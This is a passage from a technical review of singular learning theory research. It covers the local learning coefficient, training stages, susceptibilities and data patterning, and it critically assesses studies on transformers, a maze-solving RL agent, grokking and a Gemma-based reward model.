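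A network can solve these problems in two ways. It can memorise the list and weight each rule by how well it fits the examples so far, or it can use ridge regression, a general method that fits a rule from scratch and works equally well for rules that aren't on the list. For any finite list, memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but its advantage over ridge regression shrinks towards zero as the list grows.

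The researchers varied M from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a network on an endless supply of new rules. With lists of intermediate length, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it towards the memorising solution, so their error on new rules fell and then rose. An earlier group had noticed the rise in error. Carroll and colleagues added a comparison of the networks' outputs with those of the two ideal methods, and a map of all the training runs. On the map, the paths of the networks trained on intermediate lists bend towards ridge regression on their way to the memorising solution, though the map shows only two dimensions, which account for 27.5% of the variation in the outputs.

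The free-energy formula offers a reason for both halves of this behaviour. Ridge regression has the higher loss but, on this account, the lower λ, so the formula favours it early in training and favours memorisation later. A longer list should also delay the switch. For illustration, if memorising a short list lowers the loss by 0.05 and raises λ by 15, the switch comes near 2,325 examples. If memorising a longer list lowers the loss by only 0.01 and raises λ by 60, the switch comes near 66,600. With a long enough list, training would end before the switch.

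Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the competing solutions and report that the results support this explanation. There are more specific rival explanations. For a related classification task, other researchers have argued that networks learn the general method faster than they can memorise. This difference in speed would produce the same sequence even if λ played no role.

This order is the reverse of grokking, in which a general solution replaces a memorising one. Continued training can therefore make a network either better or worse on unfamiliar problems. In both this experiment and the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, performance kept improving on typical inputs while declining on unusual ones.

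### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards instead of correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the loss with the regret G, which is the best achievable average return minus the policy's average return. They also define a counterpart of the Bayesian posterior, in which a weight setting's probability is proportional to its prior times exp(−nG), with G estimated from n recorded episodes. The estimate can also use episodes from earlier versions of the policy, after correcting for how likely the current policy is to take the same actions.

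They prove that the free energy again has the form nG + λ log n, where λ now describes the geometry of the regret. A policy with regret lower by δG and an LLC higher by δλ takes over when

n / log n = δλ / δG

The main results require that no episode can earn more than the best average return from its starting point. A deterministic environment meets this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. A random environment may not, because a lucky episode can earn more than the best average.

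The theorem concerns the idealised posterior, and its exact relation to training by gradient descent remains an open problem. The researchers therefore use it to make two predictions: the regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and the LLC should rise at each drop.

They tested both on a small maze game. A mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with a larger reward for a shorter route. In part of the training episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. There are only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. Many runs passed through three phases. The table gives the average LLC estimates over 25 training runs:

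| Phase | Policy | Estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell abruptly at each transition while the LLC estimate rose, as predicted. These runs used the game settings that most often produced both transitions. With some other settings, the middle phase never appeared, and the mouse went directly from random moves to seeking the cheese.

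This design has an advantage over the transformer studies because Elliott and colleagues defined the phases without using the LLC. They used how close a policy was to each of the listed behaviours, so checking whether the LLC rose was a real test. They also report that moderate changes in the cutoff for "close" barely moved the transitions. But the result doesn't show that the LLC is a better measure than others. A policy that moves up or left regardless of where the cheese is uses little of the network, so almost any measure of how much of the network is in use would probably rise when the policy begins to depend on its input.

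During the second half of phase 3, the LLC estimate drifted down in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same behaviour, which would lower the free energy without changing the regret. The decline resembles the stages of the regression transformer's training in which the LLC fell.

The second phase also shows why the stage at which training stops can matter. A mouse that heads for the corner often finds the cheese during training, but it has learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. According to the formula, a simpler policy like this can have more weight than the intended one until the learner has seen enough episodes for the policy's higher regret to outweigh its simplicity.

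### How much freedom the analyst has

Hoogland and colleagues list four choices involved in placing stage boundaries on an LLC curve: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure slopes against training steps or their logarithm, and how small a slope counts as level. Once these are fixed, a program can find the stages without further judgement.

Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. The table for the two transformers contains six boundaries between neighbouring stages. At three of them, the curve changes direction. Two of these are on either side of the language model's one falling stage, and the third is at step 40,000 for the regression model. A change of direction will appear under most choices of slope and tolerance. At the other three boundaries, the curve slows down and then continues in the same direction, so whether there is a boundary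 depends on the tolerance.

The choice of time axis matters for these slowdowns as well. If the LLC rises by 0.001 per step, its slope against the logarithm of time is 1 at step 1,000 but 100 at step 100,000. A slowdown to the same rate per step can therefore count as a boundary early in training but not late. Hoogland and colleagues chose the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. This choice is sensible, but it builds in an assumption about how long stages should be.

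Even whether the estimate rises or falls can depend on the estimator. In Cai's digit classifiers, using a different baseline loss turned a late rise into a fall, so the same stage of training could be read as growing complexity or as simplification.

Researchers also have freedom in how they explain a stage once they have set its boundaries. Dozens of properties of a transformer can be measured, and most change at some point in training, so with enough measurements something will change in almost any interval. "Coincides" can also be used loosely, to include a change that starts early or finishes late. The researchers offered no explanation for the last stage of each transformer, which is some reassurance that they did not force an explanation onto every interval. A stricter test would count how often the LLC boundaries fall near an independently measured change, and compare that with the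 count for randomly placed boundaries.

Repeating the analysis on new seeds guards against noise in a single run but does not show what happens under other settings. The most convincing test would be to fix the sampler, smoothing and tolerance on one network, predict when a particular structure will form in another, and only then examine the second network's internals.

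## Whether geometry tracks mechanisms and anticipates new abilities

A geometric measure that rises whenever a network learns anything will coincide with the formation of every structure inside it. To be more useful, the measure would have to identify which attention head or other component took on a new role, or change early enough to predict a new ability. The claims that a measure coincides with changes in the network, locates them or predicts them are separate, and the evidence for each is different.

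### A circuit found without geometry

To test whether geometry can locate a mechanism, researchers need a mechanism found by other means. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides one that Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, uses to close brackets in the right order. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The test strings contain four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep.

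Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. Ji and colleagues disabled these 144 components one at a time, traced how information passed between them, and assigned 26 of them to a circuit. The earliest components identify each bracket, and the next layers keep track of which brackets are still open. Five heads then look up which type of bracket needs closing, an MLP turns this into a closing bracket, and the last MLPs shape the final prediction.

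To check this account, they removed the 24 dimensions that encode the open brackets from the output of the components that track them. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they removed 24 random dimensions instead, accuracy stayed near 60%.

The model learns the task gradually and never masters it, so the experiment doesn't test a sudden transition. At the end of training, it gives the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

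### Changes in curvature and changes in causal effect

Ji and colleagues measured every component at all 154 public checkpoints. Their main geometric measure is the Fisher trace, half the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher information for one component's weights. It describes how much small random noise in those weights changes the model's predictions. They compared it with the component's causal effect, or how much the predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. Both measurements use the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so every checkpoint is at an exact minimum of this divergence, even during training.

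Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the Fisher trace and changes in causal effect had a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, weight scale and training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, and a second set of strings gave similar results.

Much of this agreement reflects a trend shared across the whole model. The Fisher trace of every component fell during training, typically about ninefold, and rose again late in training. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect across all 144 components, the correlation was 0.50, almost as high as before. When they instead used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. Some of the signal is specific to individual components, since for 82% of them, the component's own effect gave a higher correlation than another component's effect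 typically did.

Two other measures were more specific. One counts constrained directions. It is the quadratic part of an LLC estimate at a very high inverse temperature, and comes to roughly half the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a low threshold. The other, called the gain Fisher, measures how quickly the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. The table gives the median correlations between changes:

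| Measure | With the component's own effect | With the median effect across the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The figure of 0.97 is hardly independent evidence that the geometry of the weights reveals what they do. Disabling a component scales its output to zero, and the gain Fisher measures the effect of small changes to that same scale. This makes the gain Fisher a convenient substitute for disabling components. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with causal effect (0.07).

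The count's correlation with causal effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, where it mattered most, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues conclude that circuit components become more important by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain. This can happen even in a model with one weight. Suppose the output is sθ, with θ = 1 and Gaussian noise of unit variance. Setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2, and the curvature in θ is s². If s grows from 1 to 3, the causal effect rises from 0.5 to 4.5 and the curvature from 1 to 9, but the LLC stays at 1/2.

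Lowering the threshold tenfold multiplied the count of constrained directions by about four, and by more at the lowest thresholds, because the curvatures range continuously from large to tiny. Pythia-1B's components therefore have no clear number of constrained directions to estimate.

### Finding the component responsible

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked the 144 components by an LLC estimate and by causal effect. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the attention heads. On brackets in natural text, it fell to 0.16 overall and was slightly negative among the heads. That comparison covers only 177 closing brackets. The researchers also had not identified the circuit for natural text, so the drop could partly reflect a different mechanism.

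The result also depends on the shape of the perturbation. These estimates used noise proportional to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. With noise of the same absolute size in every weight, the correlations were 0.86 on the test strings and 0.56 on natural text. This second set of measurements also changed the total amount of noise, so it does not show which shape is better. With the original noise, the LLC estimate and the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically (correlation 0.997). The ranking is therefore evidence about curvature, but provides little evidence about whether degeneracy adds anything to it.

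The choice of noise scale can determine whether a component seems to develop during training. For one head late in the circuit, the Fisher trace barely changed, from 0.048 at the start of training to 0.050 at the end, when the noise was proportional to the final weights. When the noise was proportional to the weights at each checkpoint, the trace rose from 0.001 to 0.050.

A component's geometry can also change because other components have changed. Ji and colleagues measured how much each source contributed to changes in the Fisher trace by building hybrid models, which took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. Later layers accounted for 44% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. The late rise in the trace came from changes in the input that earlier layers supplied. On their own, the changes in the components' weights would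 have lowered the trace. A rise in a head's Fisher trace therefore often doesn't mean that the head itself is learning something.

Fisher traces can also miss the joint effect of redundant components. The eight heads in the first layer do overlapping work, and disabling all of them does far more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces followed changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71), but not changes in their joint effect (0.03). Similarly, suppose a network outputs a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Measured separately, neither weight has any curvature or causal effect.

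Measuring pairs of components can, in principle, reveal such interactions. One measure describes how each component in a pair alters the network's response to the other. For 43 pairs in the bracket circuit, it had a correlation of about 0.15 with the part of the pair's joint effect that curvature and separate effects do not explain, compared with 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The difference held up on three new sets of strings, but a correlation of 0.15 is too weak to identify which components work together.

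### How far the sampler moves the weights

Most published LLC estimates come from SGLD, which is supposed to explore weights close to the trained network. Ji and colleagues tested how close it stayed by running it on five components and on the whole of Pythia-1B, at four checkpoints, with standard settings that included a pull of γ = 100 toward the trained weights. After 160 steps, the weights had typically moved by three times their usual size with the smaller of two step sizes, and by seven times with the larger. The sampler's noise accounts for this. With a step size of 0.00001, the noise adds up to √(160 × 0.00001), or about 0.04 per weight, which is larger than most weights in the model.

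They also defined a region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02, but none of the sampling chains ended inside it. With the smaller step size, most estimates were negative because the sampler's gradient steps were in effect fine-tuning the model on the test strings.

A stronger pull does not solve the problem. Keeping the weights within 5% of their usual size would take a γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss barely affects where the samples go. The estimate then reduces to the average rise in loss under noise of a fixed size, which is ordinary average-case sharpness multiplied by a constant.

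When samples travel far from the trained weights, the estimate can largely reflect the checkpoint's own loss. In a larger set of runs with a much weaker pull toward the trained weights, the average sampled loss for the whole final model was 10.56, compared with 1.38 for the trained weights. Giving equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a loss of 10.83, so the sampled networks did only slightly better than uniform guessing. If the sampled loss is about the same whichever checkpoint the chain starts from, the estimate is a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss, and it rises whenever that loss falls. Across the 154 checkpoints, the estimate for the whole model had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss, though the relation was much weaker after step 2,000.

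For single components, the long-range estimate partly followed how much faster than a parabola the loss rises, a trend that most components share. The estimate also rose as the model became better at representing the distance to the last open bracket (correlation 0.46). However, changes in the estimate between neighbouring checkpoints were unrelated to changes in the quality of that representation (correlation 0.02), so the estimate could not show when the representation improved.

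These findings don't overturn the earlier work on stages. Hoogland's transformers are far smaller and have different weight scales and sampler settings. Their estimated LLC also fell in three stages while the loss was falling, which couldn't happen if the estimate simply rose whenever the loss fell. But Ji's results are a reason to distrust any LLC curve published without a record of how far the samples moved and how much the predictions changed.

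### A measure that changes before hard tasks are learned

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for geometric signs that a model is about to gain an ability. He trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. He counted a level as learned once accuracy stayed at or above 50% for three checkpoints in a row.

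RankMe, the measure that did best, describes the network's internal activity, not its loss landscape. It estimates how many dimensions the network's hidden states effectively fill across 200 examples of a task. The calculation divides their singular values by the sum of those values, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting proportions. Four equal proportions give a RankMe of 4, while proportions of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2.

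In every model, RankMe collapsed during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Billa calls addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication the hard tasks, and for these the networks reached 50% accuracy only after the collapse. In the smallest network, he compared RankMe with four other measures on the eight hard task levels that it learned:

| Measure | Changed before the ability | Signal |
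|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | Clear collapse and recovery |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue for the task | 8 of 8 | Very noisy |
| Diversity of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Diversity of gradients across examples | 3 of 8 | Usually too late |
| LLC | No distinct event | Continuous change |

Curvature changed early, but the changes were hard to interpret. For modular arithmetic, the largest eigenvalue swung between 200 and 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps.

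RankMe's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard by when the networks learned them, and the collapse happened in the same early window for every task. Any event near step 500 will precede abilities that take thousands of steps to learn, and a fixed marker at step 1,000 would have done just as well. RankMe did separate hard tasks from easy ones, but within each group it predicted the order of learning no better than chance.

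The collapse also occurred where no ability followed. The smallest network showed it on multiplication but never learned the hardest level. Billa found the same in the Pythia models, on a test of ordering objects by logical deduction. In Pythia-2.8B, RankMe for this test reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. In Pythia-410M, RankMe also reached its lowest point at step 32, at nearly the same value, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. Based on the collapse alone, one would have expected the ability in both models.

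Billa's results for the LLC are even harder to interpret. He measured it only in the smallest network, with one combination of settings that included γ = 10,000. He writes in the main text that the estimate peaks near step 400 and then declines, but in the caption of a figure on modular arithmetic he writes that it rises with accuracy. He also attributes the LLC's poor performance to averaging over tasks, although he lists all five measures as task-specific in a table.

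The settings may have been part of the problem. Billa gives the inverse temperature as 1. If that is the value of nβ, only directions with a curvature well above 10,000 would count fully towards the estimate, and the largest eigenvalues he reports for modular arithmetic were far below that. The estimate would then mostly have tracked the trace of the Hessian. The LLC could plausibly change along with behaviour rather than before it, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

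### The LLC during grokking

Grokking is a better setting for testing advance warning, because a network can fit its training data perfectly long before it generalises. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studied this delay in small networks with a squaring activation function, trained on addition modulo 53. The researchers repeated their main experiment with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak while the network was still failing on new examples, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed meanwhile, so the estimate contained information that training accuracy did not.

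The trace of the Hessian, which measures curvature, gave much the same information. It also peaked before the network generalised, and it stayed close to the LLC curve until the transition was over. The LLC then fell to a plateau while the trace rose. The researchers suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network at that point while sharpening the remaining directions. The Hessian trace would have worked as well as the LLC for watching for grokking, and it takes less compute.

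The paper interprets the fall in the LLC as a move from a complicated memorising solution to a simpler general one, but its formulas do not establish this. With 1,024 hidden units, they give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for a typical general solution. These values aren't comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out its weights. The general solution would have an LLC below 27,100 only if more than about two-thirds of the hidden units were redundant. The paper allows for such solutions, but the evidence for a fall comes from the sampled estimates.

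A hundredfold change in γ would change the contribution of low-curvature directions to those estimates about a hundredfold. The researchers kept γ at 5 in every run and interpreted only the trends. They also found that networks trained with higher learning rates had lower LLC peaks and generalised after shorter delays. The learning rate could have caused both, so this does not show that a low peak leads to a short delay.

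*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether loss-landscape geometry could explain how long grokking takes. It proposed, by analogy with chemical reactions, that the logarithm of the delay before grokking depends on the change in free energy between the memorising and the general solution. In the 168 networks that grokked, out of 500 trained on addition modulo 53, the relation had the predicted slope but explained little of the variation in the delay. A second test, on toy networks that compress their inputs, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

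Even a strong relation would not have allowed a forecast, since the formula needs the LLC from after the transition. The chemical analogy also requires the height of the barrier between the two solutions, which the paper leaves for future work. The 332 networks that never grokked could have provided a more useful test. The study estimated LLCs only for the runs that did grok, so it can't show whether an early LLC estimate distinguishes networks that will generalise from those that won't.

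### Predictions made in advance

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the evidence for the LLC as a detector of transitions is largely retrospective. Researchers find a change in the curve after training has finished and match it to an event they already know about. According to the survey, nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour has the same weakness. The studies by Ji and Billa also work backwards from saved checkpoints.

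Billa comes closest to a forecast by proposing to use small models as guides to large ones. When he ranked seven benchmarks by RankMe, the order in Pythia-160M closely matched the order in Pythia-2.8B at 71 of 72 checkpoints. That could let a developer predict the large model's RankMe from a small training run that takes less compute. But the small run would not predict the large model's abilities, as Pythia-410M's failure on logical deduction shows.

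Early warning may still be possible. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the circuits for recalling facts formed before models acquired the facts, and in which attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before grammatical ability improved. A monitor would need to detect such structures without knowing in advance what to look for, and it would need a threshold fixed before training began. The survey describes a procedure in which developers choose an acceptable range for some measure, intervene when a run leaves it, and then test the model again, but no published system carries out all of these steps at scale.

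Forecasting methods that don't use loss geometry are further along. One method in the survey fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. Researchers measure how this effect varies with the amount of fine-tuning data, and can then predict whether the ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Another method uses smaller models and partly trained checkpoints to forecast which passages a large model will memorise. Missing a passage is the worse mistake here, because the developer may train a full model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a small trial run.

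## Using geometry to link training data to internal structure

Retraining a network on altered data is a stronger test than observing that two curves change together during training, since a third change may cause both. The researcher controls what differs between the runs and can predict the result beforehand. In recent work on loss-landscape geometry, researchers have used a quantity called the susceptibility, which links individual training examples to individual parts of a network, to choose how to alter the data.

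### Susceptibility

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrowed the concept of susceptibility from physics, where it measures how strongly a material responds to a weak external field. In a neural network, it measures how much the local loss of one component, such as an attention head, changes in response to a small shift in the training data.

As in the weight-refined LLC, only the weights inside one component C move. Let φ be the resulting rise in loss and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the sampled weights, so that nβ⟨φ⟩ is the component's estimated LLC. Now move a small fraction h of the data distribution onto one example z. The susceptibility of C to z is

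χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of ⟨φ⟩ with h, at h = 0)

Computing this directly would mean sampling again for every example, but there is a shortcut. The shift multiplies the probability of each sampled weight setting by a factor proportional to exp(−nβh(ℓ − L)), where ℓ is the loss on z and L is the average loss. Settings that do unusually badly on z therefore become rarer. If φ also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, give the proof that

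χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

so one set of samples, drawn with the original data, is enough for every example.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, each a component of its own, and half its data is prose and half is code. Measured from the trained values, the loss is a² on prose and b² on code, so the average loss is ½a² + ½b². With nβ = 30 and no pull towards the trained weights, the susceptibilities are:

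| Component | Prose example | Code example |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | −0.00056 | +0.00056 |
| **b** | +0.00056 | −0.00056 |

Replacing 10% of the data distribution with prose raises the share of prose from 50% to 55%. The samples of *a* then stay closer to zero, and the average of ½*a*² falls from 0.0167 to 0.0152. The prediction from the susceptibility is 0.0150.

Researchers usually take a negative susceptibility to mean that a component helps predict a token, and a positive one to mean that it suppresses the token. The example shows that a positive value can also come from irrelevance, since *a* has no effect on code.

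The example also shows that susceptibility differs from degeneracy. Each weight has an LLC of 1/2 for any mixture that contains both prose and code, yet none of the susceptibilities is zero, because they depend on curvature, which does not affect the LLC. *Embryology of a Language Model*, a 2025 study, describes a susceptibility as approximately the rate at which a component's LLC changes with the data. But the susceptibility keeps φ fixed, whereas an LLC for the new data would also use the new loss, and in this example the two effects cancel.

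The sampling temperature also affects what a susceptibility reveals. Elliott and Murfet demonstrated this with a 20 × 20 grid of magnetic spins, each of which is +1 or −1 and tends to match its neighbours. They divided the grid with a wall that had a single gap, and measured the covariance of one spin with the total of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the spin's own half reached 25 times or more the covariance with the other half, which revealed the wall. Near the temperature at which long-range order sets in, the ratio fell towards 1.

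### Watching structure form

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measured susceptibilities in the three-million-weight language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers computed these lists for 260,000 tokens at each of four checkpoints and plotted them with UMAP, a method that tries to place points with similar lists close together.

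At the end of training, the points form a long, thin body. Its long axis follows the average susceptibility across all heads, which accounts for about 95% of the variance. The researchers interpret this axis as running from tokens that the whole network promotes to tokens that it suppresses. Part of the variation along the axis could instead reflect how sensitive each token's loss is to any change in the weights.

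The body thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming. Tokens that complete a repeated pair moved to one side of the body. Among these tokens, the share of variance along the second-largest direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the thickening does not depend on UMAP.

The picture also contained a previously unnoticed structure, a fin made of spaces that follow other spaces. Tokens further out along the fin had longer runs of spaces before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count the spaces. The researchers have not found the mechanism.

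The fin depends more on the visualisation method. It disappears in a plot of the three largest principal components, so the information that separates it probably lies in directions that each hold about 0.3% of the variance or less. UMAP can create false clusters, and the researchers discarded any feature that did not appear across a wide range of values for UMAP's main setting. Average susceptibilities also change with the number of preceding spaces, which is evidence for the fin that does not depend on a plot. All four training seeds produced a fin, but only two showed a cluster of spaces separating from the body earlier in training.

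In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) then tested the fin by changing the training data. When they shortened every run of spaces to a single space and retrained, the fin's tokens spread out and lost their order. In another experiment, they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, and a new fin of brackets formed. That result needs a further control because they plotted the new model using the modified text and the original model using the original text. Long runs of brackets might have formed a fin in the original model too.

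### Influence that changes during training

If φ in the covariance is replaced with the loss on another example, the covariance measures influence, which is how the expected loss on one example would change if the other were given more weight in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that influence changes over training and can peak when a network moves between solutions.

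Suppose a Bayesian learner gives probability p to an old solution and 1 − p to a new one. If the expected losses on two examples differ between the solutions by d₁ and d₂, the covariance of the two losses is the average covariance within each solution plus

p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

If the new solution lowers both losses by 2, this term is 0.04 at p = 0.99, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 0.01. It is largest for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most. Influence can also change sign, because the covariance within the new solution may differ from the covariance within the old one. The argument assumes samples from both solutions, but the experiments sample around one checkpoint at a time.

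Lee and colleagues first tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then one mammal from another. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" at first, since both are animals, but later hindered it. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar curve, although they chose to show the sampler settings that best matched retraining.

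They also removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it near pass 3,000 did the most harm to learning "cat", and removing it near pass 6,000 helped the most. Both times matched extremes in the measured influence. This is good evidence that the influence curve identifies when an example matters, but it does not specifically support the Bayesian account, because Lee and colleagues derived similar curves from the equations of gradient descent alone.

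In a 14-million-parameter language model with checkpoints every 100 steps, influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as induction heads formed, while influence between other tokens stayed low. But the heads' induction scores started to rise just before the influence did, so influence was not an early sign that the heads were forming.

In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues made induction tokens count four times as much in a three-million-parameter transformer's loss for only 500 steps. The control run, which had the same initial parameters and data order, formed induction heads at about step 7,000. Extra weight before step 2,000 delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, while extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form earlier, as early as step 5,000. Lee and colleagues had predicted that extra weight would help when influence was falling rapidly,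 as it was in the control run during those later windows.

The experiment shows that timing matters. All runs started from the same weights, which isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how much the results would vary between seeds. The results also fit a simpler rule, that extra practice helps most shortly before a skill would form anyway.

### Choosing data to steer the solution

Patterning uses the same calculation in reverse. Arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each measured quantity and one column for each training example. Apart from a constant factor, a small reweighting dh of the examples changes the measured quantities by dμ = χ dh. For a desired change dμ, the reweighting is

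dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest reweighting that produces the change.

Wang and Murfet first used this on induction heads. They identified induction tokens by their susceptibilities and multiplied the loss on the strongest cases by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads almost never formed. At 4, they formed earlier than in the control models, whose multiplier was 1, and a model often had three instead of one or two. The experiment didn't include a control that reweighted a similar number of random tokens. The result is also unsurprising, since training does little to teach a network induction if the loss leaves out the tokens that require it. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

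A harder experiment used a task with two solutions that are equally accurate on the training data. Small transformers were trained to classify bracket sequences as correctly nested or not. In the training data, every incorrect sequence had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. Sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are not nested, show which rule a network learned. A network that checks nesting rejects them and scores near 1 on this test, while one that counts scores near 0.

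At equal loss, the free-energy formula favours the solution with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would change the gap between the two LLCs. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences, compared networks that had learned each rule, and found two useful types:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as many steps as opening ones.

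They generated more of each type, used them to replace 37% or 67% of the incorrect training sequences, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset. They also measured how the new data changed the LLCs of 15 existing networks:

| Training data | LLC of nesting networks | LLC of counting networks | Mean test score of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rose substantially | Barely changed | 0.004 |
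| More "almost equal" | Fell substantially | Fell less | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained on the "almost nested" data learned to count. The "almost equal" data shifted the balance towards nesting, but much less completely.

Only the "almost nested" data changed the LLCs as planned. Wang and Murfet designed the "almost equal" data to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered the LLCs of both solutions. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The gap between the two LLCs still moved in the intended direction, which is all their selection of examples required.

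The original dataset was the only control, so the experiment does not show what replacing the same number of sequences at random would do. Among the new examples, an "almost nested" sequence looks correct until its last two brackets, so a network can reject it by checking the final count. In an "almost equal" sequence, the count is only slightly wrong, but brackets often close before they open, which violates nesting. Someone who understood the task could have chosen both types for these reasons without measuring an LLC.

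### Larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and sorted them into 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for formatting, and different variable names shared a cluster when they followed a multiplication sign. About half the clusters (50.8%) matched features that a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many rarely active parts, had found in Pythia-70M.

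Tokens in the same cluster also tended to have similar susceptibilities in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. Gordon and colleagues linked each token to the tokens with the most similar susceptibilities in the larger model and measured the share of links that left each cluster. This share was well below that for random groups. But clustering tokens directly in the larger models produced only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling becomes harder as models grow.

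The largest intervention so far concerns a reward model, which scores the answers of a language model during training. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained one from Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion weights, on 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers. They then computed how each pair affected the model's expected loss on three parts of a benchmark. In the easy part, the better answer has the richer style, and in the hard part, the worse answer does. They reweighted the pairs to raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part, then retrained. The accuracies are averages over five seeds:

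| Part of the benchmark | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal (matched styles) | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model relied less on style, but it did not become more accurate overall. Accuracy on a different benchmark fell by 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also used the first benchmark both to choose the weights and to judge the result. A more detailed target, with separate losses for each subject area, raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points and hard accuracy by 10.2, but lowered accuracy on the other benchmark by 4.3 points.

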